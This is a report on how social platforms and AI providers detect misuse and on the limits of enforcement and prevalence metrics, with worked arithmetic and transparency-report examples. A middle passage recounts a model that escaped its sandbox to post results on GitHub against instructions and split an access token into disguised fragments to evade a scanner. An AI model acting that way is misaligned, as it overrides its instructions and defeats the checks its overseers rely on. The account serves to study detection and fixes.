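# What Platform Trust and Safety Data Reveals About Learning from AI Misuse After Release

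## How platforms and AI providers look for misuse, and what learning from it requires

Trust and safety is the work of finding and acting on abuse by the users of an online service. The term also covers the teams and systems that do this work. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, dates the first such teams to the late 1990s and distinguishes their work from computer security. A hacker who extracts private records from a database has broken a technical control. But when someone sends a threat through a social network, the network stores and delivers the message as its engineers intended, and the harm comes from the "technically correct use" of the product.

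Companies that offer AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now do similar work. Some of their users want malware, fraud scripts or propaganda, and the companies look for such requests, ban accounts and publish a few figures. Misuse here means a person using a service to cause harm or break its rules, not an AI system misbehaving by itself. Social media companies have published figures on abuse for years, so their record is the obvious place to look for what to expect from the AI providers' record, which is newer and thinner. The social media record also bears on a policy dispute, because OpenAI justifies releasing its systems step by step partly on the grounds that it learns from their misuse.

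### From rule to published total on a social platform

The process starts with written rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes roughly 80 pages of them, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). In its early years, Facebook relied on users to report posts that seemed to break the rules, and staff reviewed and removed them one by one, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Users still report posts, but software now does most of the detection. To find known material, it uses hash matching, which computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded picture and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures the company already knows to be illegal or forbidden. To find new material, it uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule.

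Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. A new classifier often has low confidence, so reviewers make the final call and the classifier learns from thousands of their decisions. Meta illustrates the difficulty with a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline that includes the computer's menu bar repeats the same falsehood and should come down. A third image looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline accurate. Software that is too lax lets the screenshot through, while software that is too strict removes the accurate version and, by Meta's estimate, millions of other harmless posts.

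Meta's *Detecting violations* reports that the company has over 15,000 human reviewers, working in more than 80 languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, newer AI systems will take over enforcement wherever they consistently outperform the existing process in tests, while people will continue to write the rules and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

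The final product is a transparency report, in which a company regularly publishes totals for abuse found and actions taken. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) combine the enforcement totals for the second half of 2025 with several other reports. Meta had already published its latest threat report in March, giving a narrative account of selected malicious operations.

### The same work at an AI provider

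An AI provider has rules too, though Carozza and Nossel counted only a little over 1,000 words in OpenAI's guidelines in late 2025. Developers first enforce these rules inside the product, by training the model to decline some requests. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved from flat refusals towards an approach that its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents as giving the most helpful answer within safety limits. A social network has no real counterpart to this, because it can choose whether to carry a post but does not write a milder version.

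Classifiers then check the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company uses versions of its model Claude as classifiers, each checking for a specific kind of violation in real time. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer. Anthropic also checks uploaded images against hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and OpenAI runs hash matching and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on what users upload to ChatGPT.

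A newer and cheaper layer of detection has the model grade its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each answer and returns the kind of harm involved, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% does not account for misuse that both the method and the classifier missed. Since June 2026, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is perhaps stronger evidence that it is useful.

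Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyses the summaries for each account, while its investigators compare unusual activity with outside evidence, including posts on hacker forums. OpenAI's investigators also follow leads. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they started with some AI-written social media posts and found a much larger operation, which promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel through a website of copied academic work. OpenAI banned the accounts.

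OpenAI's sanctions resemble those that platforms use. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing, and account restrictions or closures, which users can appeal by email. *Our commitment to community safety* adds that when OpenAI finds a bannable offence in its reviews for violence, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Published totals are sparser. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, is due in early 2027.

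Providers can also use what they find to change the product. Anthropic's safeguards staff pass harmful outputs to Claude's trainers, who can then adjust the reward models that score its answers during training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five practices: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Only monitoring and access control closely resemble how social platforms deal with their users.

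### Where the two differ

Journalists and researchers can read a public post, and the platform can watch it spread. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, says that a misinformation classifier might barely use the words of a post and rely instead on the speed and pattern of resharing. A chatbot conversation usually has one user and no resharing, and outsiders cannot read it. Sometimes the provider cannot review it later either, because Anthropic retains no data under its arrangements with some business customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on a tool that helps such customers find misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud. These differences are a matter of degree, since platforms also carry private messages and AI providers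 can still look for coordination between accounts.

AI providers also receive fewer complaints than platforms do. The target of harassment on Instagram sees the message and can report it, but someone who receives a fraudulent email does not know that a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one. The fraudster is the only person in the conversation with the chatbot and has no reason to complain. Facebook first built its system on user reports. OpenAI accepts them too, but it will receive very few about this kind of misuse.

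On a platform, the post is evidence of misuse and often the harm itself. An AI provider sees a request for help with something that will happen elsewhere, if at all. OpenAI gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who may be preparing a July 4th party, a school project or a bomb. OpenAI has people review conversations that its systems flag for violence, because automated flags can miss intent, but a reviewer may have little information beyond the conversation. By the time a user is banned, they may also have already read the answer. However, an AI provider has the advantage that it may see the planning and can refuse to help before anything has happened.

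AI models gain abilities with each release, whereas a threatening post in 2026 does roughly what it did in 2016, even though social networks have added features. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Criminals' use of earlier models is therefore a weak guide to what they could do with this one. Detection improves too, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a more capable model is better at judging its own conversations. The comparison with platforms cannot show whether detection improves fast enough to keep up.

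### Opinions on the comparison

People who work in trust and safety mostly think AI companies can learn from platforms' experience. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, want AI companies to adopt practices that platforms learned late, such as giving users a way to object to an answer and to reach a human in severe cases. They acknowledge that platform moderators judge what users post, while disputes over chatbots concern the output of the company's own product, and that US law will probably not shield AI companies from liability as it shields platforms. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues, with fewer reservations, that many of the difficulties of making AI safe are ones platform safety staff have faced for years.

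In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who worked on TikTok's safety teams, also sees close parallels but calls the potential harm from AI "qualitatively different" because the systems themselves generate, decide and act. One of Vykhrest's five lessons is that adding safety to a product already in use costs far more, and works less well, than designing it in. That lesson is in tension with any plan to learn after release, though Vykhrest gives no figures to support it.

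The strongest doubts come from within the same profession. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* treats the platforms' experience largely as a warning. Platform companies spent years arguing over whether posts should stay up or come down, whereas a chatbot provider has to decide what the model should answer. On this view, a provider that copies the platforms' gates and filters would be misdirecting its effort, because training matters more. That may well be right about where to spend money, but none of these writers tests whether platform data predict anything about AI misuse.

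### Iterative deployment and the four steps of learning

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems to the public in steps and using what the developer learns to make later ones safer. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, ties that caution to an older view in which powerful AI arrives in one jump. The company reasons that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. In discussing alignment, it concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilts the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible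 evidence of immediate danger.

Learning from misuse after release takes four steps. Someone must notice the misuse, then interpret it correctly by working out what the user wanted and how the request got past the safeguards. The developer must then fix the problem and show that the fix works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example with all four steps, although it concerns a model misbehaving rather than a person misusing one. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had allowed only limited internal use. Staff noticed that it had bypassed the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, to post results on the public code site GitHub, despite an instruction to post them only on Slack. In another task, it split an access token into disguised fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded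 that a sequence of actions could be unacceptable even if each action looked acceptable, and that its models retained instructions less well over long runs. It paused access, trained the model to retain instructions better, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

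OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original behaviour. Some of the damage also could not be undone, because although OpenAI closed the GitHub posting quickly, other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it and used the method. Still, conditions were favourable, with few users and close monitoring. They are seldom as favourable for public misuse, and fraudsters adapt to fixes. Replaying last month's fraud requests against a new classifier shows only whether it catches those requests. If fewer conversations are then flagged, the fraudsters may have given up, found wording that the classifier does not recognise, or gone to a competitor.

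### What platform experience suggests

Platform experience raises four questions about any AI provider's record of misuse.

Enforcement totals may reflect changes in detection more than changes in misuse. Meta reports that one new AI system stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. Scammers had presumably been making such attempts already, and earlier totals would have missed them. Similarly, if an AI provider's bans double, misuse may have doubled or the provider's classifier may have improved.

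In September 2017 Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, briefed the board's audit committee on hundreds of fake accounts that a Russian organisation had run during the 2016 election. One director asked whether the team had found everything. Stamos said it probably had not, and that nobody could know how much remained because no government agency or other company had shared findings that Facebook could compare with its own.

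Banned users may return to the same service (recidivism) or move to another (displacement). In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of repeat violators. Users who leave can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which their makers can't monitor or withdraw.

Fixes may stop casual misuse more than determined misuse. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes how, when platforms began to scan posts for slurs, abusers misspelled the words, embedded text in images and adopted coded language that changed weekly. Someone who posts a slur in a moment of anger is unlikely to go to that trouble. If AI misuse follows the same course, careless users will drop out of a provider's misuse figures first, and the figures will improve before the danger from skilled users has fallen much.

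## What enforcement numbers can and cannot measure

An enforcement total depends on how much misuse there is and on how well the company looks for it. Let N be the number of uses of a service in a month, such as conversations with a chatbot, and let v be the violation rate, the share of those uses that break the rules. The company's system catches a share r of the violations, which is its recall. It also acts by mistake on a share f of the harmless uses, which is its false-positive rate. The number of enforcement actions, A, is then:

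A = N[vr + (1 − v)f]

A hypothetical service has 10 million conversations a month, of which 0.1% violate its policies. Its detection system has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The system catches 4,000 of the 10,000 violations and also acts on 4,995 harmless conversations, so the company reports 8,995 actions.

Now suppose that misuse halves and recall doubles. The system catches 80% of 5,000 violations, which is again 4,000. The number of mistakes hardly changes, so the company reports 8,998 actions, three more than before, even though the service has become much safer. If misuse had doubled and recall had halved instead, the total would also have stayed almost the same.

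| | Violations | Caught | Mistakes | Total actions | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,995 | 8,995 | 44.5% | 6,000 |
| Misuse halves, recall doubles | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,998 | 8,998 | 44.5% | 1,000 |
| Misuse doubles, recall halves | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4,990 | 8,990 | 44.5% | 16,000 |

Precision, the share of actions that were correct, is vr ÷ [vr + (1 − v)f]. It is 44.5% in all three cases, so publishing it next to the total would not help a reader tell them apart. Precision is this low, even though the system errs on only one harmless conversation in 2,000, because there are 999 harmless conversations for every violation. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the company would have to cut its mistakes to about one harmless conversation in 22,000.

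Only the last column differs, and counts of enforcement actions don't provide its figures. To fill it in, someone has to label a sample of the conversations on which the system took no action.

Totals can also change because a company changes how it counts. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* attributes a rise in fake-account removals in the second quarter of 2023 to a change in the accounting period, caused by a longer appeals window.

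The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish moderation data, including indicators of "accuracy", but does not define the word. In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave harmless content alone. This measure is nearly useless for rare violations. The invented system above is 99.89% accurate, and a company that did nothing would be 99.90% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show the problem on real data in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They tested a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

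Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall. The EU's reporting template now names both, but in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy doubts that they will appear in ordinary transparency reports.

### How a metric can improve while safety worsens

Of the metrics that companies publish, prevalence comes closest to what an outsider wants to know:

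Prevalence = violating views or uses ÷ all views or uses

Companies estimate prevalence, the share of content or conversations that break their rules, by labelling a random sample. Facebook (2019) argued for this measure because it includes violations that nobody detected or reported. But growth in harmless use lowers it. If violations rise from 10,000 to 15,000 while conversations rise from 10 million to 20 million, prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.075%. It also falls when a company narrows its rules, which is why the digital rights group SMEX distrusts the stable figures that Meta reported after relaxing its policies in January 2025. Prevalence also counts a conversation that helps someone make a nerve agent the same as one that produces a spam email, so it could fall while the most dangerous misuse doubled.

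The proactive rate is a much weaker measure:

Proactive rate = actions on violations found before any user report ÷ all actions

Suppose users publish 100,000 violating posts. Software finds and removes 4,000, and the company removes another 1,000 after users report them, which gives a proactive rate of 80%. The company then makes its report button harder to find, and removals after user reports drop to 100. The proactive rate is now 97.6%, even though the software has not improved and 900 more violations stay up.

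Facebook similarly inflated the apparent success of its AI by cutting the time that reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and making changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained (Fox Business, *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*). In March 2021, employees estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech, while the published proactive rate was above 90%. Both figures can be right, because the proactive rate is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, while the employees' estimate is a share of all the hate speech that people saw. Facebook (2021) conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and pointed to prevalence instead.

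The rate can also rise when the company has not changed its practices. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the software recognises the link before anyone reports it, the rate goes up during the attack and down afterwards. An AI provider that receives almost no user reports would have a proactive rate near 100% however much misuse it missed.

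Precision has a different weakness:

Precision = correct actions ÷ all actions

A company can raise precision by acting only on blatant cases. If the invented chatbot service did so, it might catch 1,000 violations and make 10 mistakes. Its precision would rise from 44.5% to 99%, but it would miss 9,000 violations instead of 6,000. Wei and colleagues point out that a company makes this tradeoff whenever it sets the score above which a classifier acts, and that publishing both precision and recall would reveal the choice.

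An overall precision figure can also hide low precision for one kind of harm. Suppose a platform removes 300 million spam posts with 99% precision and 5 million posts for inciting violence with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 98.4%, even though it wrongly removed 2 million posts for inciting violence. For this reason, Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes measuring precision separately for each harm before estimating the number of mistakes.

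Appeals offer a check on precision from outside the company's own sampling:

Appeal overturn rate = decisions reversed ÷ decisions appealed

The share of appeals that succeed can fall without the company making fewer mistakes. If 5,000 users appeal and the company reverses 2,000 decisions, the rate is 40%. It drops to 20% if the company grants only 1,000 of the same appeals, or if 5,000 guilty spammers also appeal and lose. Many people who lose a post or an account never appeal, so the rate is not an estimate of how often the company errs.

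*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, makes better use of appeals by treating successful ones as a minimum count of wrongful removals. It contains no platform data. If a company makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the company had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The reversals must come from the same million removals, not just from the same months.

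Confirmed user reports similarly set an upper limit on recall. If the million removals were the only ones of their kind, and users then reported 140,000 violations that the company had missed, recall was at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or about 88%.

Both checks can reveal a failure, but neither can show that a company did well. A company with few reversals may have made few mistakes or ignored valid appeals. The limit on recall is especially weak for AI providers because they receive few user reports.

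### Why rare harms defeat random sampling

Sampling would settle many of these questions if violations were common. For a prevalence p and a margin of error E, the number of labelled items needed at 95% confidence is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a company would need to label about 192,000 items to estimate it to within 0.01 percentage points, and only about 96 of those items would be violations. Even then the estimate would be loose, since the margin of error is a fifth of the prevalence.

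Facebook had this problem with far fewer labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company could get about 1,000 labels a day for each policy, while some violations made up between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 items. At one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 contains no violations on about nine days out of ten. Pooling 30 days of labels helps but obscures the sudden rises that a safety team most wants to see.

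A sample without violations does not show that there are none. If 1,000 random items include no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which on a service with 10 million conversations would mean 30,000 violations. (The same arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from an absence of catastrophes.)

For its rarest violations, Facebook therefore reported an upper bound, which the true prevalence probably did not exceed. This is honest, but readers can mistake a fall in the bound for a fall in abuse. If the company labelled 10,000 items instead of 1,000 and again found no violations, the bound would fall from 0.3% to 0.03% with no change in abuse.

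Better sampling reduces the cost of measuring prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system picks items with many views and high risk scores more often than others, then gives them less weight in the estimate to correct for this. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A language model labels the items at about a twentieth of the cost of human labelling, and Pinterest can afford between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for a typical policy. The resulting figures correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports would have been a poor substitute.

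With labels this cheap, the labeller's own mistakes become the larger problem. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the prevalence that a fallible labeller will measure, which has the same form as the one for enforcement actions:

Measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Here r and f are the labeller's recall and false-positive rate. Suppose the true prevalence is again 0.05%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000. The measured prevalence is then 0.145%, nearly three times the true figure, and a larger sample will not correct the error. If real abuse then halves, the measured figure drops by only about 16%.

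A company that knows r and f can reverse the formula and recover the true value. But if it believes that f, the share of harmless items the labeller wrongly flags, is 0.12% when it is really 0.1%, its corrected estimate will be 0.028% instead of 0.05%. Measuring f that closely takes a very large number of harmless items with trustworthy labels.

Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline posts, so the company can learn something about what its users see even from an inflated figure. AI misuse may be harder to label, since the user's intent is often unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates how often conversations show signs of mental health emergencies, and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for such rare events.

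### Estimating the unseen from two incomplete lists

Biologists can estimate the size of a population they cannot count by tagging and releasing some animals, then catching a second group and seeing how many have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that this method, called capture-recapture, also works for faults in software. In principle, it could work for misuse too.

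Suppose a classifier finds 400 cases of fraud, users report 100, and 40 cases appear on both lists. The classifier found 40 of the 100 cases that users reported, so its recall seems to be 40%. If its 400 cases are 40% of the total, the total is 1,000:

Estimated total = 400 × 100 ÷ 40 = 1,000

The company has seen 460 different cases, so by this estimate it missed another 540. The method is attractive for rare harms because, unlike random sampling, it doesn't require labelling millions of harmless items.

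The method works only if the two channels are independent, meaning that a case users report is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the classifier's list. That is seldom true. Crude fraud is easy for both software and users to spot. If the true total is 1,000 but the overlap is 80 because both channels catch the same crude cases, the estimate falls to 500. The overlap can also be too small, because a platform's software may delete posts before users can report them. With an overlap of 10, the estimate rises to 4,000.

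Deliberate hiding is worse because it leaves no trace in the data. If skilled fraudsters add 1,000 cases that neither the classifier nor users detect, the three counts remain 400, 100 and 40, and the estimate remains 1,000, although the true number is now 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues considered using the same method to estimate wrongful removals, based on audits and appeals, but rejected it. Obvious mistakes are more likely to turn up in both, and they judged the resulting estimate to be "unstable to the point of uselessness".

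AI providers have the added difficulty that they often lack a sizable second list. If a classifier has found 400 cases, including two of the five that outside researchers report, the estimated total is 1,000. If it has found only one of the five, the estimate is 2,000. Two classifiers built on the same model are a poor substitute for an outside source, because they probably miss the same cases. Facebook lacked such a source in 2017, when a director asked whether it had found all the Russian accounts.

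### When a metric becomes a target

The distortions described so far are unintentional. But companies also set goals for enforcement numbers, and regulators and journalists judge companies by them. Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, the number of user reports may track abuse reasonably well at first but stop doing so once a manager's bonus depends on reducing it.

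*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the harm from pursuing a metric depends on how far the metric can stray from the goal. If the gap between them follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, pushing the metric higher eventually does little good but no real harm. If extreme gaps are common enough, the highest values of the metric go with worse results. Enforcement totals seem closer to the second case, because a single spam attack can add millions of removals that matter little to anyone's safety. A team with a removal target therefore has an incentive to pursue spam rather than a small, careful extortion ring.

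A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), gives an example from Japan. In 2024, regulators there were considering whether to make Meta verify all its advertisers, because scam advertisements were widespread on Facebook and Instagram. Internal documents show Meta learned that regulators were checking its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, for suspicious terms. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They called this managing "prevalence perception". In the final week they found fewer than 100 scam advertisements, and on the last four days they found none. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, Japan did not impose the requirement, and Meta added the tactic to a playbook for other countries.

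Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, answered that the deleted advertisements disappeared from the platforms as well as the library, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions did mean that people in Japan saw fewer of those scams. But the searches had been useful to regulators as a rough sample of everything on the platform, and they stopped being representative once Meta cleaned up those particular results. The drop in user reports may well reflect a real improvement, though it could also mean that fewer people bothered to report scams.

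Random sampling is harder to game in this way because nobody knows in advance which items the sample will contain. Pinterest also keeps measurement separate from enforcement and does not remove posts based on the labels in its prevalence system. A company can still influence the result by changing the rules, the instructions to the labeller or the set of content it samples. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a target for precision and recall in advance, with a fixed definition of the content it covers. The DSA does not require this, and it lets companies define accuracy as the share of decisions they did not reverse after a complaint. A company that uses this definition can raise its score by rejecting more complaints.

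A company that must publish a target has a reason to choose an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the company publish the target it uses internally, though outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had done so.

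## What social platforms' transparency reports show

Meta has published enforcement reports since May 2018, and they now include prevalence and precision. Meta estimates that about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence stayed level for most kinds of violation, except violent content and nudity.

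Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to "real world events". Instagram's figure rose by the same amount, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. A war that people film and share would push up both figures, but so would a change in how reviewers label posts, because Meta measures both platforms in the same way. The published estimates are worldwide, so outsiders cannot check whether the increase came from the countries where the events took place.

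Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Meta is trying to show that a fix works, which is the last step in learning from misuse. But in March 2026 it announced that AI tools would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If similar models both remove nudity and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they will tend to miss the same pictures, and the measured figure will fall further than the real one.

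### How retraining reviewers changes prevalence

Measured prevalence also rose in the third quarter of 2025, for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram and for bullying on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attribute this "largely" to better training for the reviewers who label the samples and to changes in their workflow. Retraining reviewers also raised Instagram's nudity figure in the following quarter and Facebook's violent content figure in the second quarter of 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) state that Facebook did not contain more violent content than before, and that reviewers had become better at recognising it.

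Suppose violent posts account for 0.20% of views, and reviewers recognise half of those in the sample. Measured prevalence is then 0.10%. After training, reviewers recognise 80%, and the figure rises to 0.16% although users see the same content as before. If better enforcement then cuts true prevalence by a quarter, to 0.15%, the company will report 0.12%. A reader who compares this with the original 0.10% will conclude that the platform has got worse.

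A company can make the figures before and after such a break comparable by having reviewers label the same old sample twice, once under the old training and once under the new, and publishing both results. Readers could then adjust the earlier figures, which they can't do from the word "largely" alone.

The figures for violent content on Facebook show how misleading a comparison across several years can be. The 2021 figure below comes from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), and the figures for the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

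| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2021 | 0.03–0.04% | |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely the retraining of reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

The last figure is nearly six times the first. Some of the increase may be real, especially since Meta relaxed its policies in January 2025, but Meta also retrained its reviewers at least twice over the period. Only neighbouring quarters with no retraining between them are reasonably comparable, and the move to AI measurement makes even the last comparison in the table doubtful.

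Meta tends to credit its own technology when prevalence falls, and to point to better labelling or outside events when it rises. In early 2025, however, it attributed part of the rise to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes. Each explanation may well be correct, but only Meta can test them.

### What the precision figures add

Precision also depends on reviewers' labels. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers recheck a sample of the content the company acted on and decide how much of it broke the rules. If training makes reviewers more likely to label content a violation, measured precision will rise along with measured prevalence.

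On Instagram, precision rose from "more than 87%" in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect a real reduction in mistakes, different labels, or a system that acts only on clearer cases, since Meta had been making its automated enforcement more selective. An average can also obscure a short spike in mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period".

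Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of all content posted. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of that content. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so Meta could still have wrongly removed as many as hundreds of millions.

Few of these mistakes show up in appeals. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content that it had treated as spam, while users appealed only about 21,600 such decisions. Meta must have found nearly all of those errors without an appeal, so counting only successful appeals would have made its spam filter look far more accurate than it was.

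### Fake accounts: a count and a share

Meta acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from about 4% to about 5%. These figures come from Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025.

The count is volatile because it mostly reflects how many accounts spammers try to create. According to Meta's *Fake Accounts*, the company's software often catches an account within minutes of its creation. It also blocks millions of attempts to create accounts every day, and Meta leaves these out of the count. If Meta moved a filter from just after sign-up to just before it, the count would fall sharply, but the number of spammers and what ordinary users encounter would not change.

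The share covers accounts that have survived long enough to be active, which is closer to what users care about, and it has been much steadier. Meta estimated it at 5% in the last quarter of 2021, when it acted against 1.7 billion accounts, and again at 5% four years later, when it acted against 1.1 billion. In between, the estimate dropped to 3% in early 2025 and returned to 4% in the next quarter, according to Social Media Today.

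Some of this steadiness comes from rounding. A move from 4% to 5% could be a negligible rise from 4.4% to 4.6%, or a 50% increase from 3.6% to 5.4%. Meta has also changed the denominator from monthly to daily users. Still, the rough share is more informative than the exact count about whether Facebook's problem with fake accounts is growing. The same would be true for a chatbot provider that banned a million accounts minutes after they signed up.

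### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube also estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of views, and Google's *Transparency Report* calls the result the violative view rate. The rate was between 0.63% and 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017, according to the NZ Herald. When YouTube introduced the measure about three years later, it said the rate had since improved but would not disclose the total number of views of violating videos.

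YouTube's 2017 figure is higher than any of Facebook's in the table, but this does not mean YouTube was worse. YouTube gives a single rate for all its rules except the one against spam, while Meta gives a separate rate for each kind of violation. The companies also have different rules, and watching a video is not the same as scrolling past a post.

A platform's figures can look worse because its rules have become stricter. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of changes to the figures, records that YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025 and that the violative view rate rose slightly as a result. It also records that YouTube changed how it counts terminated channels from the second quarter of 2025, so that a channel with several violations counts only once. Without the log, a reader could mistake either change for a change in abuse.

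### The DSA's database and reports

Meta and YouTube chose these measures themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves platforms less choice because it requires two separate records of the same moderation.

The first record is a public database that opened in September 2023. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it has to give the user a statement of reasons and submit that statement to the database. Each entry follows a fixed form that covers the kind of violation, the type of content, the relevant dates, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision. The second record is the periodic transparency report, which gives totals. Platforms originally chose their own format for these reports, but since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. The first reports using it cover the second half of 2025.

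The database omits the posts for privacy reasons, so a researcher can see that a platform removed a video as harmful speech but cannot judge whether the video was harmful. The main evidence of what happened is therefore the category the platform chose. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) shows that the database's 17 categories overlap. One is a catch-all for any other violation of the platform's terms. A banned product also violates those terms, so a platform can correctly file its removal under either unsafe products or the catch-all. Two platforms with identical moderation could therefore appear to have quite different problems.

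### Comparing the two records

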